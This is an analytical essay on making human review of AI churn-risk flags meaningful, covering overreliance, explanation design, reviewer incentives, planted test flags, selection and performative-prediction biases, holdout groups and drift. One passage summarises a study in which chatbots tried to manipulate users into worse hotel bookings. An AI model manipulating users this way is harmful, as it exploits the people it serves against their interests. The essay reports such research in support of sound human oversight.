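An evidence snippet can make a review faster and still mislead the reviewer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as a trade-off in which people check an answer when the benefit is worth the effort. A snippet linked to the recording makes it easy to check whether the client said the words, but no easier to check whether clients who say such things leave.

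Suppose the clinics' director really had said that it had been a frustrating few months. If 40% of clients who leave say something similar, and 20% of those who stay do too, then 32 leavers and 184 stayers in the example portfolio will have said it. The risk for such a client is 32 out of 216, or 15%. That is nearly double the base rate of 8%, but the remark alone doesn't justify even a £200 call.

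The software also chooses the snippet because it supports the flag, so it leaves out words that point the other way, such as the director's remark that the other quotes are routine. The quotation itself may be inexact, as about one in eight was in the KPN study.

A short, clear explanation may even be worse than none. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. A one-line snippet is a similar kind of explanation.

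A more recent experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether explanations increase harmful reliance. Its 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers set the AI to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer.

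Even though participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, on average they gave up one correct answer because of wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers because of good advice. Those who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude tended to switch from right answers to wrong ones more often.

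This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The correlation between being shown explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. Participants also rated the AI's transparency after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it more generously. The results suggest that feeling you understand the software can make you rely on it too much, but they don't justify removing the snippet from the screen.

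A better remedy may be to add what the snippet leaves out. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller objects that most explanations, even in designs with cognitive forcing, cover only the option the machine recommends. He proposes showing the evidence for and against each option. For the clinics, "may leave" would list the invoice complaint and the two quotes, and "may stay" would list the six years as a client and the director's statement that the quotes are routine. This remedy is untested, and a language model writing the two lists could get either one wrong.

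The arguments for showing the audio and the account history also rest more on reasoning than on experiments. The audio around the snippet would reveal the speaker mix-up in the clinics' case, but the remark about routine quotes might come ten minutes later, so the screen should also link to every mention of renewal, price or a competitor.

The account history shows whether the complaint is unusual for this client. A client who is often angry but stays for years is easy to recognise from three earlier renewals, but not from one call. The screen should mark which facts the score already includes, so the reviewer doesn't count them twice.

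### Questions, warnings and a field for reasons

The screen can also show the reviewer questions about the flag. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recommend "reflection machines", which ask why the software gave its answer, what it may have overlooked, and whether there is another interpretation. They answer the objection that such a program may have its own biases by saying that it asks questions rather than stating facts. That reduces the risk, but a question like "Have you considered that the client mentioned a competitor?" can still steer the reviewer.

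Jovchevski and colleagues don't test their proposal, but *Engaging with AI* (2025) offers some support for it. In that study, questions from the AI, written explanations and confidence levels did most to stop people following wrong advice. Visual explanations and charts of the AI's performance did less.

Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "defeaters", signals that a particular output may be unreliable. The clinics' flag could have come with the note "Both voices are on one channel, so the speaker may be wrong." That note is much more specific than the general warnings Vicente and Matute tested, which had mixed results.

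The best figures on timely warnings come from a different setting. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices while talking to chatbots that tried to manipulate them, for instance into booking a lower-rated, more expensive hotel. They followed the chatbot 72% of the time without help and 54% of the time when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other rates. The extra effort brought no clear benefit, so a longer form may not produce a better review.

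A field for reasons is still useful because it leaves a record for whoever checks the reviewer's work. But if reviewers must give a reason only when they override a flag, approving it is easier. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that such rules discourage people from disagreeing with the software.

The review form should ask for the same thing whether the reviewer confirms or dismisses a flag, such as one sentence and the time in the recording that supports it, because extra work for one answer can affect which one people choose. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking an AI's labels made fewer corrections and missed more of its errors when they had to supply the right label for each one they rejected. They also wrongly changed fewer correct labels, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. But when a flag can lead to a discount, missed errors are the more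 expensive mistake.

### Who reviews, and under what conditions

The account manager has a stake in the result, so someone outside the sales team should make the decision. The account manager should only answer factual questions, such as whether the chain always asks for other quotes. The reviewer doesn't need to be enthusiastic about the software. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of its errors, although they also rejected more correct labels.

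EDPS says reviewers need enough time, and describes what can happen when they don't have it. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used a system called Robodebt to identify welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A target of four flags an hour would fit the 15 minutes allowed here for each flag, but it would discourage reviewers from spending 40 minutes on a difficult account.

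Reviewers need authority as well as time, as some legal tests of human involvement require. In Poland, job advisers could override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A reviewer should be able to dismiss a churn flag without a sales manager's permission. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that reviewers must not have to fear the consequences of an override.

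EDPS recommends training people on how the software works, what they can do about its output, and which kind of error matters more. It also recommends showing them examples of the software failing. These examples matter because a run of correct outputs can build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that in the mammogram experiment described earlier, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the supposed AI's credibility. A new reviewer should instead begin with some known mistakes, such as a misheard negation, a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker, and a partial cancellation that the software treated as routine.

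Incentives also affect how carefully people check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because the usual arrangements give them little reason not to, and reports that new incentives reduced this overreliance and improved results. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, research by Skitka and others found that holding people accountable for accuracy or overall performance reduced errors, while holding them accountable for a different part of the task did not. A company should therefore judge reviewers by whether their decisions are correct, not by how many flags they clear or how many clients renew.

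The company also has to tell reviewers whose interests to consider. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. A churn reviewer will probably put the company first too unless the instructions also mention fairness to clients.

Having two reviewers is sometimes worthwhile. If two careful reviewers work independently and the vendor acts only on flags that both confirm, it will act on 81% of true flags and 9% of false ones. If the second reviewer sees only the 99 flags that the first has confirmed, the extra work takes 25 hours and costs about £1,000.

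| Action on every confirmed flag | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Call | £37,800 | £39,000 |
| Call with discount | £37,300 | £50,900 |

For calls, the value a second reviewer adds barely covers the cost of their time, but for discounts it is about £13,700. This assumes the two reviewers make different mistakes, and they will often make the same one if both read the same faulty transcript. The second reviewer should therefore start from the recording and not see the first reviewer's reasons.

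### Whether review makes poor software look safe

Some critics argue that requiring human review can do harm by making bad software seem acceptable. Ben Green made the best-known version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, so the policies help government agencies justify using faulty algorithms.

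The reviewer may also get the blame. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It says review should never compensate for a defective system, and that relying on reviewers can lead organisations to neglect testing. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. IBM counted on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

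Removing the reviewer wouldn't make the software any better, and the clinics would get their unnecessary discount. But this doesn't answer Green, who wants organisations to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned.

Johann Laux proposes another way to avoid empty oversight, which the EDPS also describes. Organisations should assume that reviewers will sometimes fail and plan for it by justifying the software in writing, rotating reviewers, sharing decisions among several people and publishing tests of how well the oversight works. Laux concedes that this wouldn't remove all the risk. Even a small vendor could rotate its reviewers and have someone outside sales approve the software's error rates.

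Green's objection applies to some uses of churn flags more than others. Calling flagged clients makes money even without a reviewer, so the software is good enough for that use on its own. But offering them discounts loses money unless the reviewer dismisses enough of the false flags. A vendor should therefore use flags only for calls until it has evidence that its reviewers can dismiss enough of them.

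### A procedure for the example portfolio

The vendor could review its flags as follows. The times for steps 2 to 5 add up to 15 minutes.

1. The software puts the flagged accounts in order of contract end date, with larger accounts first where dates are close, and mixes in one unflagged account for every ten flags. If a flagged client's contract ends within three weeks, the account manager makes a courtesy call at once.
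2. The reviewer reads the account history, without the score or the snippet (3 minutes).
3. The reviewer listens to the recording around the snippet, which the screen doesn't identify as such, and wherever someone mentions renewal, price or a competitor (6 minutes). They then note a provisional estimate of the risk (1 minute).
4. The screen shows the score, the snippet, the evidence for and against, and any warning about the recording (3 minutes).
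5. The reviewer confirms or dismisses the flag, with one sentence and a time in the recording or an entry in the account history as the reason (2 minutes).
6. If a confirmed flag has a low score, the account manager makes an ordinary call. If it has a middle or high score, the reviewer may propose a discount.
7. A second reviewer repeats steps 2 to 5 for each proposed discount, without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. If they disagree, the client gets an ordinary call.

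Nobody uses the flag or the review to appraise the employee on the call.

| Work | Accounts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First review of flags | 202 | 50.5 |
| Unflagged accounts | 20 | 5 |
| Second review of proposed discounts | 53 | 13.25 |
| Total | 275 reviews | 68.75 |

If the flags arrive evenly over a year, the first review takes about an hour a week. If they all arrive at once, two people each spending ten hours a week on them would need two and a half weeks.

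With careful reviewers, the vendor offers a discount to about 40 clients, of whom 36 would otherwise leave, and makes ordinary calls to about 59 others. This earns about £48,200, or £45,500 after paying for the reviewers' time. Without review, its best option is to offer discounts to the high band and call the middle band, which earns £26,800. But if both reviewers are hasty and confirm 90% of all flags, true or false, the same procedure earns only about £12,000.

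## Checking that the review works

The example portfolio earns £45,500 only if its reviewers are careful. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI systems together with the people who oversee them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or at least state as an assumption. Organisations can easily misjudge this rate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it asked about automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported human decisions. But the evidence indicated that the tools made those decisions in practice.

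Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of churn flags and the people who check them. The Hungarian investigation of Budapest Bank comes closest, but it covered the software and its legal basis, not how well employees checked the ranked list.

### What the confirmation rate shows

The share of flags that each reviewer confirms is the easiest figure to collect. In the example portfolio, 64 of the 202 flags are true, so a perfect reviewer would confirm 32%. The careful reviewer confirms 49%. The hasty one confirms 90%, or 182 flags, at least 118 of which must be false. A rate of 90% is therefore a warning, unless the software has become much more precise than the vendor assumed.

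A low rate doesn't by itself show that the review works. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each flag would confirm about 101, nearly as many as the careful reviewer, but 69 of them would be false instead of 41. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends looking at the reasons for them, the time spent and individual cases. Time is a useful check because a reviewer who clears a flag in two minutes can't have listened to six minutes of recording.

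Frequent agreement also matters because a token review may not legally count as human review. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's view that monitoring reports should identify reviewers who routinely agree with the AI's output and can't show that they really assessed it.

One good month isn't enough to show that the review works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. The vendor also has only about 17 flags a month, and the careful reviewer might confirm anywhere from 4 to 12 of them by chance, so the vendor should compare quarters instead of months.

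### Planting known errors

A company can test its reviewers more directly by mixing in flags it knows are wrong, without saying which they are. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the security officer notices.

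The vendor could plant 20 false flags and 10 true ones over the year. To make a false flag, the data team takes a call from a client that renewed and changes the transcript, for instance by swapping two speakers or turning "not" into "now". It leaves the recording unchanged. For the true flags, the team uses calls from past clients that left without anyone contacting them. The true flags are needed because a reviewer who dismissed everything would otherwise get full marks.

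| Planted flags confirmed | Careful | Hasty | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 20 false flags | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Of 10 true flags | 9 | 9 | 5 |

The 30 extra reviews take seven and a half hours and cost £300. A reviewer who confirms 6 of the 20 false flags probably has an underlying rate of confirming false flags between 15% and 52%, and one who confirms 18 probably has a rate between 70% and 97%. This sample is large enough to distinguish the careful reviewer from the hasty one, but not a rate of 30% from one of 45%. It can also show whether offering a discount on every confirmed flag loses money, which is the vendor's most pressing question. The discounts lose money once a reviewer confirms more than 69% of the false flags.

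Ranking individual reviewers takes far more planted flags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 airport officers saw over four years. They needed about 100 images per officer for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula, a test k times as long as one with reliability r has a reliability of

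k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

so 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. A vendor with 30 planted flags a year should use the results for training and not for bonuses.

The airport data also give some reason to think that planted errors measure a real skill. Officers' scores on the planted images predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them.

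Reviewers may spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 planted images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario. The figure was 65% when the system had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. The researchers worry that officers may look for signs of fakery instead of weapons. A churn reviewer might recognise last year's client or notice a contract date that doesn't fit, so the data team should make each fake from a call the reviewer hasn't heard and change as little of it as possible.

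Reviewers may also resent being tricked. The vendor can tell them in advance that some flags are planted and reveal each one right after the decision, roughly as airports do. It must withdraw every planted flag before an account manager sees it, or the manager may call a contented client about a complaint the data team invented.

Planting flags can also change how people review them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, so planted weapons may help airport officers stay alert. False churn flags aren't rare, and adding more might make reviewers too quick to dismiss flags. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that fake targets helped people find more real ones, but false alarms almost tripled in one experiment,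 to around 20%. In churn review, the equivalent mistake is dismissing a correct flag, which the 10 planted true flags would reveal.

### Counting the clients that nobody flagged

A vendor that checks only flagged accounts will find 64 clients at risk, all of them flagged, and may conclude that its recall is 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to Begg and Greenes (1983), who showed that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if doctors give only selected patients the definitive examination that establishes who is ill.

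If the vendor can wait until the contracts end, its renewal records will show, at no cost, that 16 of the 798 unflagged clients left. The vendor needs a sample only if it wants to know sooner, or if the flag is for something that only a listener can judge, such as a stated wish to cancel.

Suppose the vendor checks 200 of the 798 accounts at random and finds 4 that the software missed, or 2%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. That puts the number missed between about 6 and 40, and recall between 61% and 91%. The vendor couldn't tell from this whether its software is excellent or mediocre. Adjusting for the sample covering a quarter of the accounts narrows the range only slightly. To narrow the range for recall to between 76% and 85%, the vendor would have to check about 600 accounts.

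The 20 unflagged accounts in the review procedure are too few to measure recall. A sample of 20 would contain none of the 16 missed clients two times in three.

Reviewers' own mistakes also matter more when churners are rare. If a reviewer finds all 4 missed clients but wrongly marks 10 of the other 196 (about 5%) as at risk, the total is 14, and the vendor will estimate that it missed 56 clients instead of 16. The vendor can therefore use a sample to check what clients said, but should check forecasts against renewals.

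The vendor can learn more from the same amount of checking by selecting more of the accounts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. It then has to weight the results, so that an account with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) describes a limit of such methods when the goal is to be certain which of two programs is better. Under its assumptions, the smallest sufficient set of labeled cases is about half of a large test, and a method that always gives certainty needs labels for nearly all of it.

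### Why renewals mislead once staff act

Renewals are a reliable test of churn-risk flags only for clients that nobody tried to keep. Suppose 64 of 202 flagged clients would leave without a call, and the vendor calls all 202 and keeps 13 of the 64. The other 51 leave, so 25% of the flags appear correct instead of the true 32%, because the 13 saved clients look like false flags. If the calls had saved all 64, every flag would appear wrong. Clients that leave because of the call cause the opposite error, since they look like correct flags.

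Contacting flagged customers can make the flags look much less accurate than they were. *Increasing loyalty using predictive modeling in Business-to-Business Telecommunication* describes a campaign for business phone customers in which 6% of the phone numbers churned, compared with 34% in the control group. If the groups were comparable, about a third of the flags were right, but someone who looked only at the contacted customers would have concluded that about one in seventeen were.

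In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. That influence does more damage when a company retrains its software on the results. Suppose that, of 100 clients who mention rival suppliers, 24 would leave if nobody called them. The software scores each client's risk at 24%. The vendor calls clients above 20%, so it calls all of them, and 19 leave. The retrained software gives such clients a score of 19%, and the vendor stops calling. The next year 24 leave, the score goes back up to 24%, and the calls resume. In each year without calls, the vendor forgoes £4,000.

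Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem mathematically for medical risk scores in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If a company keeps retraining in this way, a score can settle at a value that matches the risk remaining after staff act on it, or it can alternate between two values indefinitely. It alternates if, near the settling point, raising the score by one percentage point prompts enough extra effort to cut the true risk by one point or more. A threshold can have this effect because a tiny change in the score decides whether the client gets a call. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse predictions in use.

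Scores that settle can also be wrong. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score may settle at 30%. The patient then gets milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, and the risk stays at 30%, which seems to confirm the score.

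Retraining only on clients that nobody called would limit the vendor to the 798 unflagged clients, of whom 2% left, and the software would learn nothing about the kind of client it used to flag. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have turned up in court.

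Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, studied both problems together. They give an example in which the software receives outcomes for only a tenth of the population, and retraining makes it as wrong as possible about the rest, even though its predictions change nobody's behaviour. They propose setting upper and lower limits on each unknown probability and training for the worst case. In their lending experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome.

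A vendor can estimate precision more simply by using limits. If it believes that calls keep between 10% and 30% of the clients that would otherwise leave, then the 51 that left after a call would have been between 57 and 73 without one, and precision is between 28% and 36%. This costs nothing, but the estimate is only as good as the vendor's guess about how many clients its calls keep.

### Leaving some flagged clients alone

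The more reliable remedy is to pick some flagged clients at random and not act on their flags, so that their renewals show what happens without a call. The vendor only needs to do this with confirmed flags, because clients whose flags were dismissed got no call. To test the reviewer as well as the software, it can let the reviewer decide on all 202 flags, then pick a fifth of the confirmed ones at random and not call those clients.

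| | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags left without a call | 20 | 36 |
| Of these, clients that leave | 12 (60%) | 11 (31%) |
| Dismissed flags | 103 | 20 |
| Of these, clients that leave | 6 (6%) | 6 (30%) |

Clients whose flags the careful reviewer confirmed leave ten times as often as clients whose flags that reviewer dismissed. With the hasty reviewer, there is hardly any difference, so the review has added nothing. The vendor can also use the careful reviewer's figures to estimate the software's precision at between about 22% and 41%. This range is wide, but the calls don't distort it. For retraining, the vendor would count each of the 20 uncalled clients five times, so that they also represent the 79 it called.

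If the vendor only makes calls, leaving 20 confirmed clients alone costs it about £7,600 a year, a fifth of what the calls earn after a careful review. It loses two or three clients that a call would have kept, but saves the time of 20 calls. The cost is relatively lower for larger companies. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen group, the total cost grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so it only quadruples when there are eight times as many people. A vendor with 1,000 accounts might reasonably start with the free check on dismissed flags and set up a comparison group only when it plans to retrain the software or start offering discounts.

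Leaving some clients out raises a question of fairness. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a comparison group, because such a group confines the harm to the people in it, while the alternatives make the scores less accurate for everyone. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, are more cautious. They consider a comparison group defensible for a Scottish score that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, since any harm from withholding the score is probably small and not immediate. They reject one for a hospital sepsis alarm, because a missed warning could be fatal and patients cannot consent.

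By that standard, a business client that misses a retention call has little to complain about. The vendor should still exempt private customers who have mentioned illness or debt, and it should fix any fault a client reports. The account manager shouldn't see the flags of clients in the comparison group, but should be free to call them as usual. Chislett and colleagues point out that volunteers are unlikely to be typical, though asking for them would seem fairer.

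The random draw can go wrong. *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018) describes a test of churn emails at an online retailer in which high-risk customers were missing from one group because the system assigned them incorrectly. The vendor should therefore compare the groups' sizes and scores before it looks at who renewed.

A successful campaign doesn't prove that the flags were right, either. *A Framework in CRM Customer Lifecycle* (2018) reports a test with 1,012 customers the software had flagged as doing less business after bad experiences. A random 814 got an apology by email and the other 198 didn't. Those who got one later generated 88.5% more in sales, which the paper treats as a sign that the flags were right. But nobody sent the apology to unflagged customers, who might have responded just as well.

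### When conditions change

Chislett and colleagues list several causes of *drift*, a change in the data that can make a model less accurate, and a vendor could encounter all of them. A price rise may push the base rate from 8% to 12%. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision, the share of flags that a perfect reviewer would confirm, then rises from 32% to 42%. A new mobile app may lead clients to log in to the old product less, so falling log-ins no longer signal trouble. A new speech-to-text version may change the transcripts even though clients talk as before.

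One way to notice such changes is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the share of cases in each category in an earlier period and a is the share now. Suppose 60% of calls used to be neutral, 25% positive and 15% negative, and after an update the shares are 45%, 20% and 35%. The index is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.17, or 0.22. In the design that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* proposes, anything above 0.20 triggers retraining.

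Retraining would be a mistake if the update had only made the transcripts worse. The index doesn't show whether the clients or the software changed, and it misses cases like the mobile app if log-ins fall slowly. Before switching to a new speech-to-text version, the vendor should run it on a fixed set of old calls and compare the flags with those from the current version. Because the calls are the same, any differences must come from the software.

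The vendor also needs separate error rates by language and accent. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers to review their recruitment tools for bias every month. A churn vendor with 17 flags a month would learn almost nothing from a monthly review. It would do better to compare transcripts with recordings and count mistakes in the words that decide flags, since even 50 calls contain many such words. A record of someone's accent may reveal their ethnic origin, which European law treats as sensitive data, so it is safer to log the call's language and the transcript's mistakes instead.

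Renewals can hide unfairness between groups. In the earlier example of uneven transcription, precision was 37% for well-transcribed clients and 28% for the others. If calls persuade 30% of would-be leavers in the first group to stay but only 10% in the second, perhaps because those conversations are harder, the flags will appear to be right 26% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second. The second group will still get 50% more false flags, but the records will barely show a gap. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows more generally that fairness measures shift once people act on predictions, and proposes predicting what would happen without any action.

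### Records and stopping rules

None of these checks is possible unless the vendor keeps the right records. ICO recommends logging each override with its reasons, and writing down the sampling method, the target accuracy and the errors the organisation will tolerate. For churn flags, the log should also contain:

- the score, the snippet, the threshold and the version of every program involved
- the reviewer's provisional estimate, final decision and time spent, including for confirmed flags
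- what the company did, or that it left the client alone at random
- whether the client renewed, and on what terms

The vendor should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because it will be tempted to explain away bad figures later. The limits below for discounts and calls follow from the earlier break-even points. The other two limits are matters of judgment.

| Result | Response |
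|---|---|
| A reviewer confirms 14 or more of 20 planted false flags | Stop offering discounts on that reviewer's decisions |
| Estimated precision falls below 20% | Stop calling clients without a review |
| A new version changes more than 5% of flags on the fixed set of calls | Keep the old version until someone has explained the changes |
| One group's transcripts have twice as many mistakes in decisive words | Check that group's flags against the recording only |

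With 20 planted flags, the careful reviewer would almost never reach 14 and the hasty one almost always would.

The ICO toolkit also suggests having a fallback, such as manual work, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault. The vendor's fallback is for account managers to call clients in order of contract end date, which needs no software. If flags arrive evenly over the year, switching the software off costs at most about £875 a week in lost earnings, so the vendor can afford a month's pause. Someone outside the sales team should have the authority to order one.
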